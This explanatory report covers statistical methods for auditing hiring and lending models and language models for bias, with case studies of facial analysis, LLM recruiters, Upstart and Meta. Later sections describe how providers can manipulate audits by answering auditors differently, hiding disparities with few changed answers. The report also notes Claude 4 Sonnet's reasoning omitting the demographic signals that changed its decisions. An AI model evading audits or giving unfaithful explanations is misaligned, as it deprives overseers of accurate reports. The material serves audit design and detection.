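Missing inputs matter when the auditor has to run the records through the model, but not when the provider has already attached the model's decisions to them. If the auditor has no figure for months since the last job and leaves the field blank, the screener will score a profile that differs from the real applicant's. In the cases with a large disparity, leaving out inputs pushed the measured disparity towards zero.

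Synthetic data gave the worst results in these simulations. A program generates records of artificial people with statistics similar to those of the real records, so the auditor never sees anyone's actual file. The synthetic records understated every disparity that existed, and those from PrivBayes, a well-known generator, always made the groups appear to fare equally. A provider that offered only synthetic records could therefore look cooperative while concealing a large disparity.

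The generators lost much of the relationship between race, income and work history in the real population, which a synthetic dataset has to reproduce. This is not a reason to avoid invented applicants in matched pairs, because a pair needs only to be plausible and to differ in the chosen signal.

In *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025), a plain-language summary of the research, Zaccour and colleagues conclude that people should take a worrying result seriously even if the data was imperfect, because incomplete data is more likely to hide a disparity. This is reasonable for large gaps but less safe for small ones, since their simulations show that small samples can produce a gap where none exists, and that values missing from only one group can exaggerate a small gap.

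### How many queries

Even with perfect data, the selection rates in a sample will differ a little by chance. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, explain how to work out in advance how many people an audit needs. The auditor first settles two error rates. A significance level of 5% means that, if the groups' rates are really equal, the auditor will wrongly report a gap 5% of the time. A power of 80% means that, if there really is a gap of the expected size, the auditor will detect it 80% of the time. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is

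n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)²

Here p_A and p_B are the two selection rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. For the screener, with rates of 50% and 40%, this gives

n = 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 385

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of ten points, the auditor needs about 385 applicants per group, or 770 queries. With that many, chance alone rarely produces a gap of more than about seven points, so the auditor reports bias only if the measured gap is larger. In about one audit in five, a true gap of ten points will produce a measured gap of less than seven, and the auditor will miss it.

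The formula divides by the square of the gap, so small gaps take many queries to detect. Telling 50% from 49% takes about 39,200 applicants per group, or 78,400 queries. Few auditors could run that many, and few courts would care about a one-point gap, so it makes sense to decide beforehand what size of gap would matter.

These figures apply when the auditor only has to show that a gap exists. If the auditor has to show that the gap exceeds a permitted five points, the formula uses the distance between the true gap and the limit, which is five points instead of ten, so the requirement rises fourfold to about 1,540 per group. An audit of this screener against the four-fifths rule would be inconclusive at any sample size, because the true ratio is exactly 0.8 and the measured ratio will fall below that threshold about half the time. With 385 applicants per group, the 95% range for the ratio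 is roughly 0.68 to 0.94.

The choice of measure also changes how many people a test needs. Singh and colleagues examined an income-prediction model that gave favourable predictions to 44% of White people and 35% of Black people. Detecting that gap took 855 people in total. Detecting an 11-point gap in true positive rates took 1,379, even though the gap was larger, because only people with a high income count towards a true positive rate.

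### Why matched pairs need fewer queries

The formula assumes the auditor draws the two groups independently. In a matched pair, the two applicants have the same qualifications, which removes most of the differences that create noise between groups. The auditor can learn the direction of any bias only from pairs in which the two applicants get different answers.

Another version of the screener might receive the applicant's group and take points off group B, so that in 10% of pairs it selects the group A applicant and rejects the group B one, and never the other way round. If the group made no difference, each split pair would be equally likely to favour either applicant, and six split pairs would all favour group A only once in 64 times. Six out of six is therefore significant at the 5% level, even after allowing for the possibility that all six favour group B. The auditor needs about 80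 pairs, or 160 queries instead of 770, for an 80% chance of finding at least six split pairs.

The saving shrinks if pairs also split for other reasons. If 20% of pairs favour group A and 10% favour group B, the gap is still ten percentage points, but the auditor needs about 230 pairs. Several pairs built around the same job advert also give less information than the same number built around different adverts, because a quirk in the shared advert can affect them all.

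The paired test needs fewer queries but measures less. With the real screener, it would find no unequal treatment whether it used 80 pairs or 80,000, and it would miss the ten-point gap between real applicants.

### Small groups and many comparisons

If group B makes up only 10% of applicants and the auditor samples applicants at random, detecting the gap takes about 2,100 queries instead of 770, and only 210 of them involve group B. An auditor who can choose the inputs would do better to take equal numbers from each group. Singh and colleagues show that the most efficient split depends on how much outcomes vary within each group, not on the groups' shares of the population. For the screener, that split is almost exactly half and half.

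An auditor using historical records can study only the people who applied. If fewer than about 190 of them are from group B, the auditor cannot detect a ten-point gap with 80% power, however many are from group A. An employer with 60 applicants from some ethnic group could therefore discriminate quite heavily against them, and an audit of its own records would be unlikely to prove it.

Testing intersecting groups requires more queries. Two sexes and five ethnic groups make ten combinations, and at 385 people each the audit needs 3,850 queries. If the auditor compares nine of the combinations with the tenth, each at the 5% level, even a perfectly fair screener has roughly a one-in-three chance of producing at least one false alarm. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. That raises the requirement to about 640 people per combination, or 6,400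 queries.

The auditor can reduce the number of queries needed by naming a few comparisons in advance, such as those applicants have complained about. An auditor who instead tries hundreds of combinations and reports the worst will nearly always find an apparent disparity, so a provider has good reason to ask how many comparisons the auditor made.

### Models that give different answers each time

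The screener always gives the same answer to the same 20 numbers, but a language model often does not, because it picks its words partly at random. It might recommend the same applicant in seven runs out of ten.

Randomness in the model's decisions does not change the figure of 385 per group. The formula depends only on the overall rate at which a group's members are selected, so the figure is the same for a model that always selects the same half of the people and one that selects each person at random with 50% probability. The auditor should spend the budget on new applicants rather than repeated queries about the same ones, because new applicants average out both the differences between people and the randomness in the model's decisions.

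Randomness affects matched pairs more, since some pairs will now get different answers by chance, favoring either applicant. The auditor can estimate how often this will happen by submitting the same application twice and counting how often the answers differ. Without that baseline, a single pair in which "Emily" succeeds and "Lakisha" fails proves very little. The auditor also needs to use the employer's prompt and settings, since changing either can alter the selection rates and the amount of randomness.

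### Choosing each query in the light of earlier answers

All these calculations assume that the auditor picks applicants without looking at previous answers. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) began the study of methods that use previous answers to choose the next applicant and so need fewer queries. In the paper's method, the auditor knows what the applicant population looks like and which family the model belongs to, but not the exact model. For instance, the auditor might know that the screener is a weighted sum with a cut-off.

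Every answer rules out some of the possible formulas. If the screener rejects an applicant, the auditor can discard every set of weights that would have selected them. The auditor then calculates the largest and smallest selection-rate gaps that the remaining formulas would produce in the population. If these are 0.14 and 0.06, the true gap must lie between them, and the auditor can report 0.10 with an error of at most 0.04. If that is not precise enough, the auditor looks for the applicant whose result will narrow the range most and queries the screener again. Choosing the best possible query takes too much computing to be practical, so Yan and Zhang also designed a randomised version that comes close.

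Reducing the margin of error from ten points to one takes about 100 times as many queries with random sampling, but only about twice as many if the auditor learns the model's formula, provided the formula is a simple weighted sum and the data are well behaved. But an auditor who learns the formula has in effect copied the model, which the provider wanted to prevent. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proposes learning only how the groups compare, partly to limit this exposure.

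The approach also requires the auditor to know the family of models. *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu, 2024) argues that an auditor with only API access may not know this, and that the method is hard to apply to complex models such as deep neural networks. The paper's alternative treats the model's yes-or-no output as a sum of terms, each capturing the effect of one input or a combination of inputs. The auditor estimates the largest terms and calculates the gap from them.

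This works for any type of model but gives up much of the theoretical advantage. For selection-rate gaps, the number of queries in Ajarra and colleagues' guarantee grows with the inverse square of the margin of error, as it does for random sampling. They do report smaller errors than existing methods in their experiments.

### BAFA: active auditing for language models

*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models with a method called BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditor). BAFA measures a gap in ranking quality instead of selection rates. For each group, the auditor calculates the AUC, which is how often the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen correct case than to a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The gap is the difference between the two groups' AUCs.

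BAFA uses small stand-in models based on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, because nobody can list all the large language models that fit a set of answers. After each batch of queries, the auditor trains two stand-ins that must match the scores received so far, one with the largest possible gap between groups and the other with the smallest. The auditor then queries the texts on which the two disagree most, and stops once their gaps are close enough to each other.

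Hartmann and colleagues tried this on two pools of about 50,000 texts. They used comments from news sites to test a hate-speech detector that they had trained to be biased, and short biographies to test OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, which they asked to name each person's occupation and give its confidence from 0 to 100. They compared BAFA with stratified sampling, which draws at random from each group in proportion to its size. The table gives results for the main version of BAFA, averaged over 20 runs.

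| | News comments | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | About 0.14 | 0.02 to 0.045 |
| Queries to get within 0.05: BAFA | 80 | 148 |
| Queries to get within 0.05: stratified | 452 | 212 |
| Queries to get within 0.02: BAFA | 144 | 340 |
| Queries to get within 0.02: stratified | 5,956 | 1,748 |
| How often BAFA's range contained the true gap | 95% | 33% |

BAFA's headline result is 41 times fewer queries than stratified sampling on the comments. That figure is rather imprecise, because the number of queries stratified sampling needed varied widely between runs, with a 95% range from 1,268 to 7,652. The biographies are closer to a real audit, since nobody planted the bias, and on them BAFA needed about five times fewer queries. The biography result for a margin of 0.05 means little, because the true gap was smaller than 0.05 and an auditor could have achieved the same accuracy by guessing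 zero without sending any queries.

Knowing when to stop querying is a bigger difficulty. The researchers could count the queries needed because they had already calculated the true gap from the whole pool. A real auditor would have only BAFA's range, and for the biographies that range missed the true gap two times out of three. It usually missed by only about 0.01, but that is a large error when the gap itself may be 0.02. Hartmann and colleagues attribute the misses to the mismatch between BERT and the much larger model, and advise auditors to treat the range in such cases as a rough guide, not a guarantee.

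BAFA also needs scores, known groups and a true answer for every text in the pool. An auditor who gets only "select" or "reject" from the screener could not use it as it stands. Retraining the stand-ins after each batch also takes a lot of computation, so the method makes most sense when queries are scarce or expensive.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is sufficient

An auditor can also save queries by choosing applicants at random and stopping early if the bias is obvious, but doing this with an ordinary statistical test produces too many false positives. An auditor who tests at the 5% level after each tenth of the data, and stops at the first significant result, will wrongly conclude that a fair model is biased about 19% of the time.

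*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) uses a test that lets the auditor check the results after every answer. It describes the test as a game in which a sceptic starts with $1 and bets that the model is unfair. In each round, the auditor submits one random applicant from each group. Suppose the sceptic stakes 20% of the money on group A. The money grows by 20% if the model selects only the group A applicant, shrinks by 20% if it selects only the group B applicant, and stays the same if it treats both alike.

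A sceptic who starts with $1 and bets that a model is unfair cannot expect to make a profit if the model is fair, however much they stake on each bet. By Ville's inequality, their chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most one in 20. The auditor can therefore declare the model unfair as soon as the sceptic has $20, and will wrongly flag a fair model at most 5% of the time, however often they check the total.

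For the screener, 30% of rounds favour group A and 20% favour group B, so the money tends to grow by about 1% a round. At that pace it reaches $20 after around 300 rounds, or 600 queries. A stake of 20% is the best one for this gap, but a real auditor would not know the gap in advance. Chugg and colleagues' method adjusts the stake as answers come in, so it takes somewhat longer. The main benefit is that the test ends much sooner when the bias is worse than expected.

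Chugg and colleagues also extend the method to models that change during the audit and to applicants the auditor did not sample uniformly, provided the auditor can correct for how they were chosen. The basic test can never show that a model is fair, because if the sceptic's money stays near $1, the screener may be fair or the gap may just be small.

Pitsiorlas and colleagues designed a sequential test that can also end in a pass. After each query, the auditor compares how well the answers fit a gap above the permitted limit and a gap below it, and stops when one fits sufficiently better. They set the limit at five points and the budget at 4,000 queries, and ran each test 20 times. For a model with a 17-point gap, the auditor reached the right verdict every time, after 191 queries on average. For a model with a nine-point gap, the test took 2,349 queries on average, and a quarter of the runs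 ended without a verdict.

Equal opportunity gaps were harder to settle. For a model with a gap of 7.5 points, 80% of the runs were inconclusive. A conventional test with 3,362 people got the right answer every time, but this was almost certain to happen because the researchers had calculated the right answer from those same people. The early-stopping test almost never gave a wrong verdict, but its thresholds lack the betting method's exact guarantee.

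When the auditor could see the model's raw internal score for each person instead of only its decision, the average number of queries for the nine-point gap fell from 2,349 to 708. However, this test compares average scores, which can differ between groups even when selection rates are the same. For equal opportunity gaps, raw scores did not consistently reduce the number of queries.

Testing many groups is also a problem for sequential tests. With ten groups, the standard correction would require the sceptic to reach $200 instead of $20 in at least one of ten separate games. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, point out that this correction uses only the strongest evidence. If the screener is slightly unfair to all ten groups, the auditor can reach a verdict much sooner by multiplying the ten sums together. If it is unfair to only one group,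 averaging the sums works better, because losses in the other nine games would reduce the product. Bharti and colleagues combine the two rules so that the auditor does not have to know in advance which situation applies. The auditor can then conclude only that the screener is unfair to at least one group, and needs a further test to identify which.

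## What tests through an interface have found

Outsiders with only a paying customer's access have found large disparities in commercial AI systems, and some companies changed their products as a result. Tests that find little or no bias are harder to interpret, because other auditors have tested similar models in a different setting and found considerable bias.

### Gender Shades and face analysis

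In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT, and Timnit Gebru, who worked for Microsoft's research arm, tested three commercial services that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. The services came from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++.

Buolamwini and Gebru had to build their own audit set because existing ones contained so few people with darker skin. IJB-A, a US government set of 500 public figures, included only about 22 darker-skinned women. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist graded each person's skin on a six-point scale, and they counted the top three grades as darker. They determined each person's sex from names, titles and appearance, so that they could check every output against a correct answer. Sending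 every portrait once to each of the three services takes 3,810 queries.

The error rate for darker-skinned women reached 34.7%, while no service had an error rate above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The set contained about 270 darker-skinned women and 385 lighter-skinned men, so sampling error alone gives the first figure a 95% range of roughly 29% to 40%, and the second amounts to about three mistakes. An overall accuracy figure would have hidden most of this gap. If a service got 34.7% of the darker-skinned women in IJB-A wrong, those mistakes would add only 1.5 percentage points to its total error rate.

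Nearly all the darker-skinned faces came from Africa and nearly all the lighter-skinned ones from Europe, so differences in photography could have contributed to the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru tested this on the South African faces alone, about a fifth of which were lighter-skinned, and found the same pattern. They could not tell from the answers why the services failed. The companies might have trained them on too few darker faces, or the cause might be partly cameras' default settings, which suit lighter skin.

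*Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Raji and Buolamwini, repeated the audit and found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months. Their error rates in identifying the sex of darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, though IBM's new version still misclassified about 17% of these women. The study also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's service misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.50%, although their overall error rates were only 8.66% and 6.60%. Amazon objected that the researchers had used an outdated version, and that guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising who they are.

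The contrast suggests that bad publicity pushed the three named companies to act. But nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos a year earlier, so they may have been improving too. The follow-up also used the same portraits, so it cannot show how much the new versions improved on other kinds of photograph.

These error rates are out of date. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw the features that infer sex and age. Official testing has concentrated on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. NIST, the US standards agency, tests companies' algorithms for this on its own computers. It has found that some algorithms produce false matches far more often for some groups than for others, while other algorithms show much smaller differences.

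### Language models as recruiters

*Gender Shades* measured errors, but a recruiter's decision has no agreed correct answer, so auditors of language models have mostly used matched pairs. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* sent its invented candidates through hosted APIs to 14 models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview for every candidate. The race test took 48,048 queries per model. The table shows some of the gaps in percentage points.

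| Model | Race gap | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.12 towards White names | 1.92 towards men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80 towards women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 towards Black names | 2.12 towards women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 towards Black names | No clear gap |
| GPT-5.4 mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model from 2023 and the only one that favoured White names. Its gap was between 1.82 and 2.43 points (95% range). It picked only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. Nine of the 13 newer models favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points (Meta's Llama 3.1 8B). Two of those nine results are no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

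The researchers suggest that developers overcorrected when they trained newer models to behave well, and that later training has moved some models back towards neutrality. OpenAI's results fit this explanation, with a gap that first favoured White names by 2.12 points, then Black names by 0.61, and then was no longer measurable. But the claim that bias reversed between generations depends on a single old model, and the researchers could not see how any company had trained its models.

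A gap of two or three percentage points matters more when few candidates succeed. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment with human recruiters, employers called back about 6.5% of applicants with Black names. That was 3.2 points lower than the rate for applicants with White names, a selection-rate ratio of about 0.67.

### How realistic details change the result

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found much larger gaps. Adam Karvonen is an independent researcher, and Samuel Marks works for Anthropic, which made one of the models they tested. They took 111 real CVs from information technology workers, changed the names to signal race and sex, and asked each model whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt also included one of four instructions not to discriminate. Comparing two versions of each CV under all four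 instructions takes at least 888 queries per model.

These instructions worked in simple prompts. Four open models, whose weights anyone can download, had race gaps of less than two points. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name and location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, Mistral Small's gap rose from two points to 11 in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of six to nine points. The largest average gap in any setting was about 12 points, and some individual instructions produced gaps of up to 15.

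The effect was hard to predict. When Karvonen and Marks asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to reason before answering, the gap disappeared. It came back when they added that only candidates in the top 10% should get an interview. Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates and women. Because Meta's description mentioned "people from all backgrounds", the researchers removed all such language, but the gap stayed about the same size. They do not know what causes it.

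They also checked whether a model's explanations would reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the demographic signal changed, but its written reasoning did not mention race or sex in any of these cases. An auditor who reads a model's explanations but does not compare its decisions could therefore miss the bias.

With the open models, Karvonen and Marks could go further, because they had the weights. As a model reads a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about White people and for texts about Black people, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, after some rescaling, is a direction u along which the model's activations differ by race. For each new list of activations v, they replaced the part that lies along u with a neutral value b, halfway between the two groups:

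v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

They did the same for sex. The gaps then fell below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below one point. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

The edit also worked when a CV had no racially distinctive name but mentioned a college alumni group. Without the edit, the models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory. Because an edit based on explicit signals of race reduced this gap too, the models were probably using the college as a sign of race. An auditor with only black-box access could have found the preference for Howard, but would have had much more trouble separating the effect of race from that of the college's reputation or location.

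### Why the studies disagree

Both hiring studies tested Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its race gap was 0.37 points in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* and at least six points when Karvonen and Marks gave it details about Meta as the employer. The gaps were in the same direction, but the settings were very different. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* used short invented profiles for entry-level jobs and gave only the employer's name, the job title, the location and the date. Karvonen and Marks used full CVs from one profession, a description of the employer and an instruction not to discriminate. Google may also have changed the model between the two tests. Neither paper reports a response from the providers.

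The choice of outcome also matters. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested four open models on mortgage lending, using real applications from the data that US lenders report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. The researchers compared versions of an application that placed the home in a mostly minority or a mostly White neighbourhood. They used four prompts, three of them written to reduce bias or give the model a role, and collected 267,936 answers, or 16,746 for each combination of model and prompt.

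The models' stated reasons for refusing a loan differed by neighbourhood. The anti-bias prompts did not reliably reduce these differences and sometimes increased them. The prompts also widened the gap in how often the models gave the reason "Other", which leaves applicants with nothing to correct or contest. An auditor who counted only approvals would have missed these differences. One of the four models was Llama 3.1 8B, the model that most favoured Black names in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, so a model's behaviour in hiring may not reliably predict how it treats borrowers.

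The mortgage test also has limits. A neighbourhood can signal wealth and house prices as well as race, so race may not explain all the differences. The researchers also wrote the prompts themselves, so the results show what these models can do, not what any particular lender's system does. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) states more generally in its subtitle that "instrument effects", the effects of how the auditor runs the test, rival demographic bias.

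### What a clean result is worth

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found a race gap of 0.14 points for GPT-5.4 mini, which is indistinguishable from zero. The test used 24,024 pairs, enough to rule out a gap of one point or more, but only for that prompt and that kind of candidate. Testing more pairs would reduce the random error but would not show what happens when an employer pastes its careers page into the prompt.

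An auditor worried about this could spread the same budget across many settings. Suppose a model favours group A in 20% of pairs and group B in 10%. Testing about 500 pairs in each of 45 settings would give an 80% chance of detecting that ten-point gap in any given setting, after correcting for 45 comparisons. That would take about 22,500 pairs, slightly fewer than *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* used for a single prompt. The auditor could no longer detect gaps of one or two points, but would be much more likely to find a setting with a large one.

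Testing the employer's actual prompt would be better still. Querying GPT-4o directly does not show how a recruitment product built on it behaves, because the product's maker adds instructions that an outsider cannot see. Even if a test of the finished product finds no bias, that result holds only until someone edits those instructions. The 20-number hiring screener has no prompt, so a pair that gets equal scores today will get equal scores at every employer until the software company changes the weights.

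Auditors should also check how many candidates the model selects. Karvonen and Marks had to use the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet when they tested an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. A model that rejects nearly everyone will have a tiny selection-rate gap, even if the gap could be larger under a less demanding instruction.

A positive result is easier to use than a negative one. If an auditor finds a reliable ten-point gap with a realistic prompt, the model discriminates in at least that setting, even if tests in other settings find no gap.

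### Upstart: 26 loan quotes

In a rare case, outsiders tested the model of Upstart, an American online lending platform, through its public website, and an independent monitor later obtained internal data. Upstart uses machine learning to assess borrowers for its partner banks, and its model considered where applicants had gone to college.

The Student Borrower Protection Center's *Educational Redlining* (2020) describes the outside test. The centre, a consumer group, used Upstart's online quote tool to ask for $30,000 to refinance student loans. The applicant was always a 24-year-old analyst in New York with a salary of $50,000 and $5,000 in savings, and only the college changed. These were the offers for a five-year loan:

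| College | Interest rate | Fee | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York University (NYU) | 16.34% | $1,231 | $42,288 |
| New Mexico State, which has many Hispanic students | 19.23% | $1,862 | $44,011 |
| Howard, a historically Black college | 21.29% | $1,960 | $45,785 |

The Howard graduate would pay about $3,500 more than the NYU graduate, but over three years the difference was $583. The centre said its other hypothetical applicants showed a consistent pattern, but it published no margin of error.

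Upstart's chief executive, Dave Girouard, called the test "both anecdotal and not reflective of the real world", according to KPBS's *Graduates Of Historically Black Colleges May Be Paying More For Loans* (2020). Relman Colfax, the law firm that became the monitor, later summarised Upstart's written reply and the centre's response. Upstart said the centre had requested 26 quotes over two and a half months, all using one person's credit report. Both the credit report and Upstart's model had changed in that time, and the company attributed about half of the price differences to these changes. It added that the Howard applicant had received a better rate than about half of the 26. The centre replied that the credit score had not changed in any relevant way during the period its own report covered.

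Even by Upstart's account, about half of the difference remains. An auditor can preempt this kind of objection by requesting the same quote at the start and end of the test, which shows how much prices drift when nothing about the applicant changes.

Upstart also cited its own tests, which it had reported to the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In those tests, its model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model would have, with similar increases for every racial group. The bureau did not repeat the analysis. The figure also does not address the complaint, because if approvals rise by the same percentage for every group, the ratio between groups does not change.

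The quotes could not show how the model used an applicant's college. After five US senators wrote to the company, Upstart told them that it sorted colleges into groups, mainly by the average admission-test scores of incoming students. Welbeck and Kaufman (2020), who worked for the centre, recreated the groups from public data. They found only two historically Black colleges in the top half, and Howard had been the only one there at the time of the test. The centre's main example was therefore the historically Black college that Upstart's grouping treated best, and graduates of the others may have received worse offers.

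### Upstart: the monitor's inspection

Upstart changed the model before any inspection began. It stopped using test scores and instead grouped colleges by their graduates' average income. It also adjusted the income figures for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one minority group. If graduates of such a college earn 10% more than the average for minority colleges, the model now treats the college as 10% above the average for all colleges.

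In December 2020 Upstart, the centre and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed to appoint Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) reports the first test results. The monitor used data on people who applied in the first quarter of 2021, with race estimated from surnames and addresses. It set every loan to the same amount and length so that differences in what people asked for would not affect the comparison.

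Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90% of White applicants' rate, and the monitor treated a ratio below 90% as a gap that matters in practice. The public version of the report leaves out the exact ratio. Women's approval rate was also lower than men's, but the ratio was above 90%. Hispanic applicants had a higher approval rate than White applicants. Black, Hispanic and female applicants faced somewhat higher prices, but the differences were too small to meet the monitor's standard.

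The monitor left out applicants whom every partner bank's own rules would have excluded, so it could attribute the approval gap largely to Upstart's model. It found no evidence that any individual input acted as a close substitute for race, but it could not check whether several inputs did so in combination.

Relman Colfax's third report (2022) found that the approval gap had continued into 2022. The monitor had also searched for a fairer model by trying different combinations of inputs and settings, and found one that would probably have met Upstart's business needs with a smaller gap for Black applicants. Such an alternative can decide a disparate-impact claim, as in employment law. But Upstart had already updated its model, so the monitor recommended that Upstart search for such alternatives in future.

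Upstart and the monitor never agreed on how accurate a fairer alternative model had to be, according to Relman Colfax's final report (2024). Suppose the existing model scores 80 for accuracy, with a margin of error of two, and a fairer model scores 79. The monitor would accept the fairer model because 79 is within that margin. Upstart wanted to measure the difference between the models directly. Two models tested on the same applicants share much of their random error, so a one-point difference can be statistically clear even when each score is uncertain. The monitor answered that a clear difference may still be too small to affect the business. Upstart adopted nearly all of the other recommendations. It called approval gaps "an industry-wide challenge", National Mortgage News reported.

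Both investigations raised concerns about how the model treated Black borrowers, but they found different problems. The centre found higher prices for a Howard graduate under the old model. The monitor found lower approval rates for Black applicants under the new model, but no price gap large enough to meet its standard. These results are compatible because Upstart had changed how it treated colleges in between, and because most Black applicants did not go to Howard, so higher prices for Howard graduates would not necessarily produce a large price gap for Black applicants overall.

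Only the monitor could measure approval rates among real applicants, separate the model's effect from the banks' rules and look for a fairer alternative. But it took no position on the centre's test and did not examine whether the new treatment of colleges had made a difference. Of the two, the centre's test of 26 quotes is therefore still the only published one that changed an applicant's college and recorded what happened to the price.

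## Checking that the auditor gets the same answers as users

An auditor who picks the right measure, submits enough applications and does the arithmetic correctly can still get misleading results if the system answers the auditor differently from real applicants. The researchers who tested face analysis, hiring models and loan quotes all assumed that the companies' systems treated them like any other customer.

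That assumption could fail for the hiring screener. The software company might recognise the auditor's account and give it different answers than other users get. This is answer manipulation, part of what researchers call fairwashing. The account might also connect to a different version of the screener from the one employers use, or the company might change the weights a week after the audit. The API might leave out steps that affect real applicants, such as a filter that runs before the screener or a recruiter who reviews its choices.

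An API that leaves out later steps in the hiring process can mislead an auditor even when every answer is genuine. Suppose the screener selects 50% of group A applicants and 40% of group B applicants, a ratio of 0.8. If a recruiter then rejects one in ten of the selected applicants from group A and one in four from group B, the final selection rates are 45% and 30%, a ratio of 0.67. An auditor who sees only the API's answers will still calculate 0.8. To find the difference, the auditor needs either the employer's records of final decisions or test applications submitted the way real applicants apply.

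### Meta's ad library

The best-documented case of a company preparing for regulators' queries concerns scam ads rather than bias. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public ad library to judge how well the company dealt with scams on Facebook and Instagram. According to a Reuters investigation based on internal documents, republished by Carrier Management (2025), Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find scam ads. They repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted ads that looked fraudulent, both from the library and from the platforms. The documents described the aim as making such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists".

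Within a few months, the staff reported finding fewer than 100 such ads in one week, and none in the last four days. Japan did not introduce the identity checks on advertisers that Meta had feared. Meta then used the tactic in other countries. Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), a fuller copy of the Reuters report, quotes a document that describes keyword lists for each country as "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

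Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said this was not misleading, because the company had also removed the ads from its platforms, and fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platforms. Users did stop seeing the deleted ads. But the regulators were using their searches to judge the whole platform, and the results stopped being a fair sample once Meta used the same searches to decide what to delete. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act over scam ads, as AsiaOne's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reports.

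Researchers have also received misleading data when the company may not have intended to mislead them. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) lists several such cases. Facebook gave academics a dataset with errors that undermined their published work, and it changed its algorithm without notice during a study of political polarisation. TikTok's interface for researchers has returned data that did not match what users saw.

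*Fade to grey* (Le Merrer and Tredan, 2026) compares deliberate manipulation of audits to the diesel emissions scandal, in which cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. An AI provider may not need to detect the test, because regulators often have to announce an audit in advance and then use an account that identifies them. The European Commission can make a provider switch off logging that would track the Commission's work, which partly addresses this problem.

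### How few answers a provider has to change

Godinot and colleagues calculate the smallest number of answers that a provider must change to bring a selection-rate gap down to the permitted level:

changed answers = (true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

In a balanced audit set of 400, each group has 200 members, so changing one decision moves a group's selection rate by half a percentage point. Changing two decisions is therefore enough to hide a disparity of one percentage point.

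A disparity of 0.01 means little in a sample of this size, where chance alone can produce a disparity of nearly 0.10. But larger disparities are also easy to hide. If the auditor allows a disparity of 0.05, the software company can bring the screener's disparity of 0.10 within the limit by changing ten of the 400 answers. If only 40 of the 400 applicants belong to group B, it needs to change only two.

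The auditor can try to catch this by including verification queries, for which they already know what the model tells ordinary users. For example, an employer could submit 20 invented applicants through its own account and pass the answers to the auditor, who then includes the same 20 people in the audit. If the provider changes m answers out of n, and the auditor has k verification queries, the chance that at least one of them reveals a change is

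P = 1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

Here q is the probability that the provider fails to recognise a verification query. If it never recognises them, q is 1, and the chance of catching two changed answers in 400 with 20 verification queries is

P = 1 − (1 − 2/400)^20 ≈ 0.095

The auditor has about a 10% chance of catching at least one changed answer. If the provider recognises one verification query in five, the chance falls to about 8%. Hiding five points of the screener's gap is riskier for the provider because it takes ten changed answers, which gives the auditor a 40% chance of catching at least one.

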